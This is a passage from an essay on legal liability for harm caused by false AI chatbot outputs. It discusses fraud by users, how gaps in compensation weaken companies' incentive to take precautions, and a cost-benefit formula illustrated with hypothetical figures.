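Deliberate deception is easier to condemn legally, but its victims do not always find it easier to get compensation. Fraud laws apply to a swindler who uses a model to write false letters, and section 310 applies to knowing falsehoods that cause physical harm. But the swindler may be abroad, anonymous or penniless. The victim might then sue the company that made the model. The company did not intend the fraud and can argue that the swindler's act was the real cause. If the swindler ran a freely downloadable model on their own computer, its developer may be unable to tell that it was misused.

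These gaps also weaken companies' incentive to prevent harm. The trial judge in the gas leak case reasoned that companies which don't face the full cost of accidents will spend too little on precautions, as Cuéllar recounts. If a company pays for only a share s of the harm that its false outputs cause, it saves money by taking a precaution only when

B < s × p × L

Suppose a better way of handling questions about chest pain would cost a company $2 million a year and prevent ten serious injuries, each causing $1 million of harm. The precaution is worthwhile, since it prevents $10 million of harm. But if only one in ten injured people receives compensation, the company saves just $1 million and loses money by acting. These figures are invented, and a company may also act to protect its reputation or because its staff care about users.

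A driverless-car company also avoids paying for some of the harm it causes, but a crash is much harder to miss than a false answer. For false answers, the share of the harm that the company pays for is probably lowest where people have no way of discovering the error, as with the tenant who never brings a claim. Making it easier to win in court would do little for that tenant, because somebody would first need to tell them that the chatbot had been wrong.
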